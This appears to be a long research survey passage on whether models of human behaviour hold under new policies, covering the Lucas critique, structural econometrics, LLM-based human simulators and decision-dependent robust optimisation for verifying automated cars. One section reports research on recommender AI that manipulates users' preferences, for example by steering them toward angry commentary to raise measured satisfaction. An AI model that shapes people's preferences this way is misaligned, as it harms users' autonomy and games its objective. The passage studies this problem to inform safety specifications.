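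Todd and Wolpin show that economists can sometimes forecast the effect of a new programme without a formula for utility. Suppose a woman has unearned income y and could earn w by working, and a proposed programme would pay b to women who don't work. Under the programme she would have y + b if she stayed at home and y + w if she worked. A woman without the programme faces the same choice if her unearned income is y + b and her wage is w − b. To forecast how women with y = 100 and w = 300 would respond to a payment of b = 80, an economist can therefore count how many women with an unearned income of 180 and a wage of 220 work now. This method assumes that the two groups of women are alike in other respects and that taking the money carries no shame.

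Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf extended the idea to whole economies in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023). They assume that households and firms care about a central bank's rule only because it determines the interest rates they expect, and that responses are roughly proportional to the size of the change. An economist can then imitate a new rule by adding up the measured effects of past policy surprises.

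Suppose that after a rise in oil prices the bank normally raises interest rates by 1 point this year and announces a further half-point rise for next year, and inflation goes up by 2 points. Past surprise changes in interest rates show that a one-point rise this year lowers inflation by 0.4 points, and that announcing a one-point rise for next year lowers it by 0.6. If the bank ignored oil prices, neither increase would happen, and inflation would rise by 2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 points. This calculation avoids the Lucas critique without estimating anyone's preferences, because people in it expect the same path of interest rates as they would under the new rule.

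The method needs surprises about interest rates at many different dates, but economists have good measurements of only a few, so they often have to approximate. It also fails if the rule affects behaviour other than through the path people expect. In Lucas's account of inflation, for example, an erratic policy makes sellers less responsive to their own prices, whatever path they expect. For an automated car, the equivalent of a measured surprise would be a change in its behaviour that drivers knew about in advance and believed. The brief, unannounced variations in an ordinary road trial would not qualify.

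### Forecasts that somebody checked

McFadden tested his model on a railway that did not yet exist. In the early 1970s his team surveyed commuters around San Francisco before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, known as BART, was running, and interviewed them again in 1975. His account in ACCESS Magazine (2002) gives these shares of journeys to work:

| Mode | Actual | Predicted | Error in points |
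|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden's was almost exactly right, but he writes in ACCESS Magazine that it was partly "right for the wrong reasons". His team overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still use buses once the trains were running. One would also expect the error on buses from the defect in the logit formula, because a new train is a closer substitute for a bus than for a car.

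Later forecasts by other people were much worse. According to Transfers Magazine (2019), Don Pickrell found that, across all ten federally funded urban rail projects operating in 1989, forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. ACCESS Magazine (2016) remarks that few later forecasts came close to McFadden's in accuracy, even though his models were freely available. These errors reflect more on planning agencies than on logit models, but one good forecast by a model's inventor is a weak guide to what others will achieve with it.

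A Mexican school subsidy provided a harder test. In the late 1990s the government randomly divided 506 villages into 320 whose poor families received payments for sending their children to school and 186 whose families did not. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the result using only families who had received nothing. (The final version of the study is Wolpin and Todd's *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).)

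School was free, so there were no differences in fees to learn from. But children who went to school gave up a wage. In the simplest version of the model, a family sends its child to school if it values schooling at more than the wage w, or more than w − b if there is a subsidy b. A subsidy of 50 pesos therefore has the same effect as a wage 50 pesos lower, so Todd and Wolpin could use differences in child wages to predict the effect of a subsidy. The full model follows couples from marriage until the woman is 59. Each year they decide whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. A couple with three children aged 12 to 15 has 54 choices in a single year, so Todd and Wolpin had to approximate the solution.

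The model predicted that 74.9% of girls aged 12 to 15 in subsidised families would attend school, and 74.4% did. For boys it predicted 77.1%, and 76.3% did. But its predictions for families without the subsidy were mostly a few points too low, so it overestimated the subsidy's effect. For girls the error was small. One version of the calculation gave an increase of 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys the model predicted a similar increase, but the experiment found a smaller one that was usually indistinguishable from zero. Among children who had fallen behind but had finished sixth grade, the model overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

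Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict the effects of policies that the experiment had not tried. They calculated that if the government stopped paying for grades 3 to 5, which nearly all children complete anyway, and raised the later payments by 43%, the gain in schooling would be about a quarter larger than under the original programme, at the same cost per family. The experiment offers only indirect support for this, because every subsidised family faced the same schedule of payments.

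Todd and Wolpin report in their survey that a much simpler model by Phillippe Leite and others, which ignores the future and treats each sibling separately, also gave reliable forecasts of the effects of school subsidies in Mexico and Ecuador. But they also describe failures. Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio studied how the Mexican payments affected what urban families ate. Richer families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food, so a standard model of demand predicted that the share would fall when families received the money, but it rose. Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that it rose because the government paid the money to women, which gave them more say over spending. Among households headed by single women, where the payments could not shift control in this way, the estimated relation stayed stable. If they are right, the old relation was invariant to changes in how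 much money a family had, but not to changes in who controlled it.

Jeremy Lise and co-authors used a model of job search to predict how Canadian welfare recipients would respond to an earnings supplement. The predictions matched the experimental results well in British Columbia, but in New Brunswick fewer people found work than the model predicted.

Researchers usually adjust a structural model until it fits, so its fit to the data they used is weak evidence that it is right. Todd and Wolpin recommend holding back some data, ideally from people who faced a different policy. They cite an analysis by Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin in which a policymaker hires modellers who are rewarded for good fit. In its numerical example, the policymaker does best by giving them data on only the treated group or only the control group, and testing their predictions on the other. A verifier could likewise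 require a behavioural model's builders to predict the effect of a real policy change before seeing the results.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure of accuracy called completeness. It compares a model with a naive guess and with the best prediction possible from the same inputs, and gives the share of the gap that the model closes. In several laboratory settings, such as choices between lotteries, simple economic models are nearly complete. This is encouraging because Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of human behaviour in general could be both accurate and readable. But completeness on data from a single policy does not show how well a model will predict under another. All three rows of the table of payoffs above would have the same completeness on data from the first road, yet their predictions for a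 car that always gives way differ by up to 37 points.

### Structural parameters that moved

Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether deep parameters are stable. Sergi distinguishes two positions in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, a history of the debate. One school held that a model built from individual optimisation has stable parameters by its nature, while Keynesians replied that stability had to be tested statistically. Lucas himself, writing with Thomas Sargent in 1979, called the question empirical. Many central banks have nevertheless justified their models by claiming that individual optimisation makes the models immune to the critique.

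In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez allowed the parameters of a standard model of the US economy to drift, with the people in the model aware that they might. The parameters that describe how firms set prices did drift, and they moved with inflation. Such models give each firm a fixed probability of being able to change its price each quarter, but real firms choose when to review their prices. A price left alone for a year loses about 2% of its real value when inflation is 2%, but about 9% when it is 10%, so firms have good reason to review more often when inflation is high. The modellers had probably mistaken a decision rule for a structural parameter fixed by technology.

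Preferences may be no safer to treat as fixed. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After the fourth week, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose and settled at about twice their earlier level, and they did not fall when the centres dropped the fine.

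A random-utility model would represent the fine as a cost of being late and, as long as parents prefer more money to less, would predict fewer late collections whatever its other parameters are. Gneezy and Rustichini consider two explanations for why this prediction failed. The fine may have turned an obligation to the staff into a service that parents could buy, and removing it did not bring back their guilt about being late. Or parents may have feared a worse penalty, such as losing their place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. In the second case the fine changed parents' beliefs but not their preferences, so a structural model with the right beliefs could have predicted the result. But nobody had measured those beliefs, so in practice the model would have made the same error.

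The level of risk that drivers accept is a more promising candidate for an invariant. Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, describe *homeostasis* theories, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep some quantity constant, such as the risk or difficulty they experience. Such a theory would let us predict risk compensation, one of the explanations offered for the smaller gaps ahead of Waymo's cars. Suppose the risk a driver perceives is proportional to k/g, where g is the gap they leave when cutting in and k depends on how well the car behind brakes. If an automated car halves k, drivers who hold perceived risk constant will halve the gap, for example from 10 metres to 5.

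Some evidence supports this. Drivers in a simulator sped up when a system helped them stay in their lane, which cancelled the safety benefit the system had at a fixed speed. The researchers then reduced the help above the speed limit, and drivers settled near the limit. So the theory was useful for design as well as explanation. But the rival theories disagree about which quantity drivers hold constant. A strict version of the theory also implies that no safety feature drivers can feel will ever make them safer, which seems too strong. People can also regulate only the risk they perceive. If they overestimate the car's brakes, the actual risk will rise while the perceived risk stays the same.

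### When the system changes what people want

So far, the policy has changed preferences only by accident. An AI system that interacts with the same people for months could change their preferences systematically. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and co-authors, 2024) models this by extending the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function, which represents their preferences, can change over time and in response to the system's actions.

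Suppose a news service can show a user careful reporting, which they value at 6 a month, or angry commentary, which they value at 4. After a month of commentary, their tastes change and they value commentary at 8. Over a year, reporting scores 72. Commentary scores 4 + 11 × 8 = 92 by the tastes the user has at the time, but only 48 by the tastes they started with. A system trained to maximise the user's satisfaction over the year, measured by their tastes at the time, will therefore show commentary and change those tastes.

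This causes two problems for a safety guarantee. The behavioural model has to predict how preferences change, which a model with fixed payoffs can't do. If the specification refers to what people want, it also has to define which of their successive preferences count. Carroll and co-authors compare eight ways of doing this and find that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. A specification about physical outcomes, such as collisions, doesn't have to choose between preferences, but the behavioural model still has to predict how they change if the car makes drivers more impatient.

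### Saying which policies a parameter survives

"Structural" originally had a more modest meaning than it does now. Heckman points out that Leonid Hurwicz's classic 1962 statement defined a relation as structural if it stays the same under a particular class of policy interventions. Such a relation supports forecasts for policies in that class. On this definition, a parameter is structural only relative to a specified set of policies. The Mexican families' demand for food, for example, was structural for an ordinary rise in income but apparently not for one paid to women.

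A world model could state the class explicitly. Write Π for the class of policies, φ for the preference parameters and Φ for the set of parameter values that the evidence has not ruled out. The behavioural premise is then:

for every policy π in Π, b(π) = B(π, φ) for one fixed φ in Φ

where B is the calculation that turns preferences and a policy into behaviour. The verifier would first check that the proposed policy belongs to Π, and then that it meets the specification for every φ in Φ.

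In the example, let Φ contain every pair of payoffs for mild-need drivers with G between 0.5 and 5 and L = G + 2, a range that data from a single road might not narrow further. The payoffs of drivers with an urgent need, the mix of needs and the 15% limit on braking are unchanged. If the system gives way 70% of the time, it brakes in 14.4% of encounters when G = 2, which is within the limit, but in 17.9% when G = 5. If it gives way 60% of the time, it brakes in at most 11.9% of encounters, so it stays within the limit whichever payoffs in Φ are the true ones. Data from a second road would shrink Φ and might allow the system to give way 70% of the time.

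The description of Π needs more than a range for q. For this car, it might require that drivers can't distinguish the car from a human-driven one, because the estimate includes any embarrassment they feel about cutting in on a person. It might exclude fines and payments, since the parents in Haifa did not respond to a fine as they would to a cost. It should also limit the number of such cars. Fernández-Villaverde notes that a shop can learn from an experiment where to put its soft drinks, but that a government that moved them in every shop would also change prices and diets. Finally, the description should set a date after which somebody has to estimate the preferences again.

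Some of these conditions concern the policy, and a computer can check them. That φ stays fixed throughout Π is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it has to come from forecasts like those for BART and the Mexican villages, made for policies that differ from the baseline in the same ways as the new one. If the search for a safe policy finds one that pays drivers to wait, the verifier should return no result until someone has measured how drivers respond to being paid.

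## Language models and other learned simulators of people

A structural model can forecast behaviour under an untried policy, but only after someone specifies what people want and believe. A large language model might make that step unnecessary. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of which explains why people did what they did, and anyone can describe a new policy to one in plain words. The model may have learned how people reason about incentives well enough to derive their response to a car that always gives way. But it may have learned only regularities that held under past policies, in which case its output would be a much more detailed version of b̂ but still an estimate of behaviour under π₀.

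### A transformer in a simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on a problem where they knew the right answers. They trained it on data simulated from a New Keynesian model, a standard structural model in which households and firms look ahead and prices adjust slowly. They then had it predict what would happen in a policy regime that was not in its training data.

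Over 50 simulated periods, the forecasts of output, inflation and interest rates closely matched the true values, although they understated the largest swings. Tracing the effects of a single shock, such as a surprise change in interest rates, was harder. The transformer usually got the initial direction right and the eventual size roughly right, but its predictions oscillated and overshot along the way, and sometimes changed sign. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the transformer's mean squared error and greatly overestimated the immediate effects of shocks.

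After comments from readers, Gupta and Imas added the caveat that the transformer had received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs. They ran a second version that received only the outcomes, and it still clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring hidden conditions from data.

Neither version puts the network in an engineer's position before deployment. In the first version, the network takes the policy's parameters as an input and has presumably seen them vary in training, which is like having data from many policies. In the second, the network apparently forecast each period from the history so far, so it could learn the new regime from that regime's own data, much like the forecasters Lucas described. In the blog post *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, kawine is more optimistic and compares the result to chess, where programs that searched deeper beat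 programs full of human expertise. But a chess program can play out any position under the true rules, and nobody can do that for an untried policy.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, reports a broader test with eight simulated economies. (DSGE models are the family of structural models that many central banks use.) Xu trained several kinds of network on data from one policy, then changed the policy rule. The transformer's errors below are in units of how much the variables normally vary:

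| Change of policy | Trained on the old policy only | Trained on simulated data from many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.9 | 0.31 |
| Cheaper entry for new firms | 15.1 | 0.30 |
| Stricter rule against inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Errors were large where the new policy moved the economy outside its previous range, and small where the economy stayed within it. The last row is a New Keynesian economy, the kind Gupta and Imas used, so their test may have been one of the easier ones.

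The good results in the right-hand column depend on extra data from the structural model, which Xu solved again for each policy. The test policies also lay within the range the extra data covered, and Xu has not yet run a version that leaves out a whole regime. Xu argues that where behaviour depends on expectations, only solving the structural model again can give the right answer, and more data from the old regime cannot. A network trained this way is therefore no more reliable about new policies than the structural model that produced its data.

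### Simulated workers who respond to a planner

Language models can also play the people themselves. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 copies of a small language model invented biographies based on US census statistics, and had each copy choose its weekly working hours. Another copy acted as a government planner. It set income-tax rates, waited for the workers to adjust and then revised the rates. Its rates produced social welfare within 10% to 35% of what a textbook formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez achieves.

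Saez's formula depends on how much people's earnings fall when tax rates rise. In the simulation, this response follows largely from a utility function that the researchers wrote. It adds up the value of income and subtracts a cost of working, ψlᵟ, where l is hours. If every extra dollar is worth the same to a worker who keeps w per hour, the best choice is

l = (w / ψδ)^(1/(δ − 1))

When a tax cuts take-home pay by 10%, hours fall by 10% if δ is 2 but by only 5% if δ is 3. The workers' prompts also include whether their last change in hours raised their utility and which way to adjust their hours next. Recovering the textbook result therefore shows that language models can maximise a function they are given. It is weak evidence about real workers, because the paper compares its tax rates with Saez's and with current US rates but does not check its results against how people responded to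 an actual tax reform.

In another version, workers lose utility when the language model judges that someone with their biography would resent the tax. This does draw on what the model has learned about people, but Karten and colleagues don't check those judgements against real taxpayers. They write that letting workers vote for a new planner mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules then evolve with the economy, but voting doesn't make the simulated response to any given rule more accurate.

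### Predicting a choice and producing one

The best-known model trained directly on human behaviour is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and co-authors introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned an existing language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models and generalised to altered tasks and new subject areas.

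Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones is easier than producing realistic behaviour from scratch. In one of their tests, which resembles a change of policy, one of two options is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap without warning after 50 rounds. On data from a simple learning model standing in for people, Centaur predicted the next choice better than the original language model did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. A rule that always repeats the last choice has the same weakness. If a player switches once in 100 rounds, the rule mispredicts only that round, but it would never switch when playing by itself.

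The failure isn't universal. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that Centaur playing by itself reproduced the mixture of strategies people use in another task, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which is otherwise critical, accepts this result. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. Namazova and colleagues reply in effect that a simulator can be useful without one. This seems right, but without a mechanism, the main reason to trust a simulator's predictions under a new rule is how well it has predicted behaviour under other new rules.

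### Forecasting experiments before anyone has seen the results

Experiments provide such a record, since each one measures how behaviour changes when people's circumstances do. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects, including those from studies still unpublished when its training data ended, but systematically overestimated their size. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85.

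*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, and compared their forecasts with results that became public after each model's cut-off date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of results, and for five of the six models the ranges contained between 75% and 83%.

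This is good evidence for the hope, because the models could hardly have memorised the answers. It is weaker evidence about how people adapt to a deployed policy. Of the 39 papers Vivalt began with, 37 were randomised studies, and only two examined actual policy changes (bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits). A trial usually reaches few people for a short time, so participants have little chance to learn from one another how to exploit a new rule. A range that contains the true value 80% of the time is also little help to a verifier concerned with an event that happens once in 100,000 encounters.

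### Realistic answers and wrong effects

An engineer who picks the simulator that best matches existing data may get one that predicts the effects of interventions poorly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes. The models' errors were 7% larger than those of regressions fitted to human data when predicting individual answers, but 2.1 times as large when estimating the effects of the experiment's 11 messages. Across countries, accuracy about answers and accuracy about effects were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

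Li and Ji also used only the control group, who had seen no message, to choose a prompting method for the models. The method that best matched their answers made the estimates of the messages' effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The control group corresponds to data from the baseline policy, π₀, so engineers who select a simulator by its fit to that data could make the same mistake. The models were weak by current standards and these errors have probably shrunk since, but a newer model could still fit the baseline well and mispredict how behaviour changes.

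The errors were largest for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in one model's simulations, which suggests that the model partly inferred actions from attitudes.

Another objection is that simulated people are too alike. Researchers usually measure an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them, so if simulated people vary half as much as real ones, the same difference looks twice as large. To address this, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model, Chiron, to reproduce the published averages and spreads of human answers as well as individual choices. On experiments excluded from its training, Chiron predicted the direction of effects correctly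 90.5% of the time. Its average error in their size was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for leading general-purpose models. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, likewise found that training on past experiments improves predictions for entirely new ones.

The general-purpose models did far better in Vivalt's study, with an average error of about 0.10 for GPT-6 Astra. The studies differed, but part of the reason may be that she asked the models to predict the effect directly instead of imitating each participant. A verifier, however, needs simulated people who can respond to the car from moment to moment, which a forecast of an average effect doesn't provide.

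*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects further objections. Language models' answers favour Western values, and the models may have memorised the studies used to test them or may behave differently when they recognise an experiment. Tests on results published after a model's training cut-off largely answer the memorisation objection. The paper also finds that simulated people care less about the future than real people do, which matters more for adaptation. In the earlier example, a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 stopped taking the tight gap once cars always gave way. A simulated driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep taking it, so the simulation would match the baseline data perfectly but miss the adaptation.

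### Tests on real changes of policy

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, used a language model and ten invented residents to simulate how people in the United Arab Emirates moved around as pandemic restrictions changed. They calibrated the simulation on one period and tested it on a later one. Its average error over six kinds of place was 20.7% lower than that of a standard statistical method, but it did better on three kinds and worse on the other three. The lower average was due to workplaces, without which the simulation's average error was about 18% higher than the statistical method's.

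The test period did not isolate a new kind of policy, and the language model had probably learned from text written after the pandemic. For policies the government never adopted, Koaik and colleagues checked only that the results were plausible, for example that stricter rules kept more people at home.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) has a better design. The researchers projected the epidemic forward from 13 dates, giving their model the policies that the authorities later adopted but no data on hospital admissions after each date. This separates errors in predicting people's response from errors in predicting the policy. But the policies could still resemble ones the model had already seen, so success wouldn't show that it can handle a new kind of policy.

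### Holding out a policy

The test that matters for a safety guarantee is to withhold all data from one policy, describe that policy to the simulator, and score the change in behaviour that it predicts. Write b̂(π) for the simulator's prediction under policy π. For a withheld policy π′, the error is

[b̂(π′) − b̂(π₀)] − [b(π′) − b(π₀)]

Withholding random observations can give the opposite ranking. Suppose that drivers cut in during 10% of encounters under the old policy and 30% under the new one, and that 95% of the recorded encounters come from the old policy:

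| | Old policy | New policy | Change | Average error on random encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cut-ins | 10% | 30% | +20 points | |
| Simulator A | 10% | 12% | +2 points | 0.9 points |
| Simulator B | 14% | 33% | +19 points | 4.0 points |

A scores better than B in a test on random encounters, although A misses nearly all of the adaptation. Engineers can measure behaviour under the old policy directly, so they could add B's predicted change to the measured 10% and get 29%, which is almost right.

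Published evaluations rarely test predictions against the observed effects of a separate policy. *Economic World Model* (2026) reports a 94.9% overlap between simulated and actual household consumption, but judges its policy experiments by whether the results make economic sense. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) withholds data from 2017 to 2025, so it tests forecasts for a later period but not for a separate policy.

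For an automated car, the withheld policy could be one company's software, or a major update, once drivers have had time to learn it. The simulator's training text would also have to predate any description of how drivers reacted. The sample size is the number of policies, however many encounters each one provides. A simulator that passed on all 20 withheld policies could still fail on up to 14% of similar policies, at 95% confidence, and this bound would not cover a policy unlike any of those tested.

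Most of the text used to train language models predates people's adaptation to current AI systems. According to Vivalt, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, just before Alhuraish and colleagues published their study of cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars, and that study used recordings that were already years old. Much of what people had written about automated cars before then was opinion or guesswork about how they would behave around them. A simulator that infers actions from attitudes, as Li and Ji's models seemed to, could turn those guesses into confident predictions.

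### What an auditor can check

With a structural model, an auditor can dispute the preferences φ and the class of policies Π for which they are supposed to hold. A language model has billions of parameters, none of them labelled as a preference such as a driver's gain from cutting in. Gupta and Imas are pessimistic about extracting whatever structure their transformer learned.

An auditor can still require a fixed version of the simulator, the exact prompts, a list of the policies its training data cover, and its results on policies withheld from that data. Some checks need no human data. For example, Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages to argue the opposite case. The predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. Engineers could describe a car that always gives way and one that never does, and reject any simulator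 that predicts the same number of cut-ins for both.

The verifier could also run the car against simulated drivers. It could easily simulate the 300,000 or so cut-ins needed to bound the rate of dangerous ones, and nobody would be at risk. But the bound would apply only to the simulator's drivers, and more runs would not change the gap between b(π) and b̂. Simulation is more useful for finding problems. If simulated drivers discover a way to exploit the car, engineers can try it on a test track, though real drivers with years of practice might still find ways that the simulated ones missed.

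## Optimization when decisions change the uncertainty

However good a behavioural model is, engineers must choose a policy without knowing exactly how people will respond. One branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning, has methods for choosing when the decision itself changes what is uncertain. For example, a shop that lowers a price expects more customers, and a planner who strengthens a road expects shorter delays after a storm. These methods mostly take the link between the decision and the uncertainty as given and use it to calculate the best decision.

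### Averages and worst cases

*Stochastic optimization* assumes that the planner knows the probability of each outcome, and looks for the decision with the lowest average cost. *Robust optimization* assumes only that the outcome lies in some *uncertainty set*, and looks for the decision with the lowest cost in the worst case. Write x for the decision, u for the uncertain quantity and c(x, u) for the cost. The two problems are then:

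- stochastic: choose x to minimise the average of c(x, u) over u drawn from P
- robust: choose x to minimise the largest c(x, u) over all u in U

Bomze and Gabl (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Preferences in Robust Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* that the stochastic approach uses more information, but its problems are often too hard to solve exactly, and the planner may not know the probability distribution P. The robust approach needs less information and its problems are often easier to solve, but it tends to give overly cautious answers.

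*Decision-dependent uncertainty* replaces P with P(x) and U with U(x):

- stochastic: choose x to minimise the average of c(x, u) over u drawn from P(x)
- robust: choose x to minimise the largest c(x, u) over all u in U(x)

P(x) corresponds to the distribution map in performative prediction, and a decision that solves the stochastic problem is performatively optimal. U(x) contains all the outcomes that might follow decision x but gives no probabilities for them.

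### Changing an outcome and learning it

Researchers usually distinguish two types of decision-dependent uncertainty. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Feng, Feng and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of each. In type 1, the decision changes the probabilities, as when a company lowers its price and demand rises. In type 2, the decision affects when the planner learns an uncertain value, but not the value itself, as when someone must drill an oilfield to determine its size.

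*A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Zhang and Feng, 2020) divides type 2 further. In type 2a, the decision determines whether the uncertain quantity exists; for example, a product that never goes on sale has no demand. In type 2b, the decision determines whether anyone observes the quantity.

They illustrate type 2 with a factory. A firm needs a capacity of 59 and has a design whose true capacity, somewhere between 35 and 75, will be unknown until the factory is built. To be certain of meeting demand, the firm would have to build two. It could first build a small pilot plant, whose capacity p will be between 5 and 10. The full-size factory's capacity is then within 5 of 10 + 6p. If p turns out to be 9.5, the range shrinks to between 62 and 72, and one factory is enough. Building the pilot plant reduces the firm's uncertainty about the design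 without changing the design.

Drivers who meet an automated car in a road trial learn its policy, so the trial, unlike a pilot plant, changes the behaviour it measures. The rate at which drivers cut in on a car that always gives way is uncertain in all of these senses, because it depends on the policy, doesn't exist until such cars are on the road, and becomes known to engineers only if they record it. Drivers' adaptation is a type 1 change, while collecting more baseline data is only a type 2b improvement.

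### A fixed set and a set that moves

An example shows what can go wrong when the uncertainty set doesn't depend on the decision. Let x be the share of encounters in which the car gives way, and u the share in which a driver tries to cut in. The car then brakes in a share xu of encounters, and the specification allows at most 15%. The engineers want x as high as possible within that limit, because drivers have to pull back when the car doesn't let them in.

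In an invented example, up to 30% of drivers would like to change lanes, and more of them try when the car gives way more often. Let x be the fraction of the time the car gives way, let u be the share of drivers who try to change lanes, and let U(x) contain every u from 0 to 0.3x. Under the baseline policy the car gives way half the time, so engineers will have seen values of u up to 15%.

| Set the engineers use | Condition | Highest x allowed | True worst case for braking |
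|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from baseline data: 0 to 15% | 0.15x ≤ 0.15 | 100% | 30% |
| Fixed, covering every policy: 0 to 30% | 0.3x ≤ 0.15 | 50% | 7.5% |
| U(x): 0 to 0.3x | 0.3x² ≤ 0.15 | 70.7% | 15% |

Optimizing against the set from baseline data is unsafe. It allows a car that always gives way, and once drivers know this, the car could brake twice as often as the specification allows. Optimizing against the wider fixed set is safe but needlessly cautious, because it assumes that 30% of drivers might try to cut in on a car that gives way only half the time, which U(x) rules out. Engineers whose data came from cars that always give way would be too cautious for the same reason.

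*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) gives an example of excessive caution on a road network. Any road may take up to 50% longer than normal, but the total delay cannot exceed the equivalent of one road at its maximum delay. The planner can strengthen one road, which cuts its largest possible delay by 80%.

| Method | Route | Normal length | Worst case |
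|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the uncertainty | A–C–B | 95 | 127 |
| Fixed set | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Set that depends on the decision | A–E–C–B, with C–B strengthened | 95.3 | 108.1 |

With a fixed uncertainty set, A–E–C–B has a worst case of 127.3, so the planner would reject it. It becomes the best route only when the planner decides which route to take and which road to strengthen at the same time.

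### Why these problems are hard

The condition 0.3x² ≤ 0.15 is easy to solve because it has only one variable, but products such as x² make a problem with hundreds of variables much harder.

To solve an ordinary robust problem, planners replace the search for the worst case with a second optimization problem, called its dual. The dual assigns a multiplier to each of the limits that define the uncertainty set, and the worst case equals the sum of each limit times its multiplier. If the limits are fixed numbers, this sum is linear in the multipliers, and standard software can solve very large problems. In U(x) the limits depend on x, so the sum contains products of decisions and multipliers. The problem is then generally not convex, and a solution that is better than all nearby ones may still be far from the best.

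Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the costs and constraints are linear and the limits of the uncertainty set only shift in proportion to the decision. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about yes-or-no variables. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is yes, x₂ is yes, or x₃ is no", and the task is to find values that meet at least one condition in every clause.

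The robust version of this problem gives each clause an uncertain quantity that is at most 1 and no lower than any of the values for its demands, such as x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₃. The planner chooses each x between 0 and 1 to maximize the worst-case total of these quantities. With m clauses, that total reaches m only if every quantity has to equal 1, which requires every clause to have a demand that is met. A fast method for all such robust problems would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

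The problem is more manageable if the decisions that affect the set are yes-or-no choices. Let λ be a price from the dual and M a number known to be at least as large as λ. The product w = λx can then be replaced by four linear conditions:

0 ≤ w ≤ Mx and λ − M(1 − x) ≤ w ≤ λ

The first pair makes w equal 0 when x = 0, and the second makes w equal λ when x = 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can often solve. Nohadani and Sharma also give a smaller version for uncertainty sets in which each decision lowers the upper limit of one uncertain quantity, as strengthening a road does. This version needs about half as many of the main constraints, and its speed advantage grows with the size of the network. Feng and colleagues note that the same approach leads to a nonconvex problem when decisions are continuous, such as the share of encounters in which a car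 gives way.

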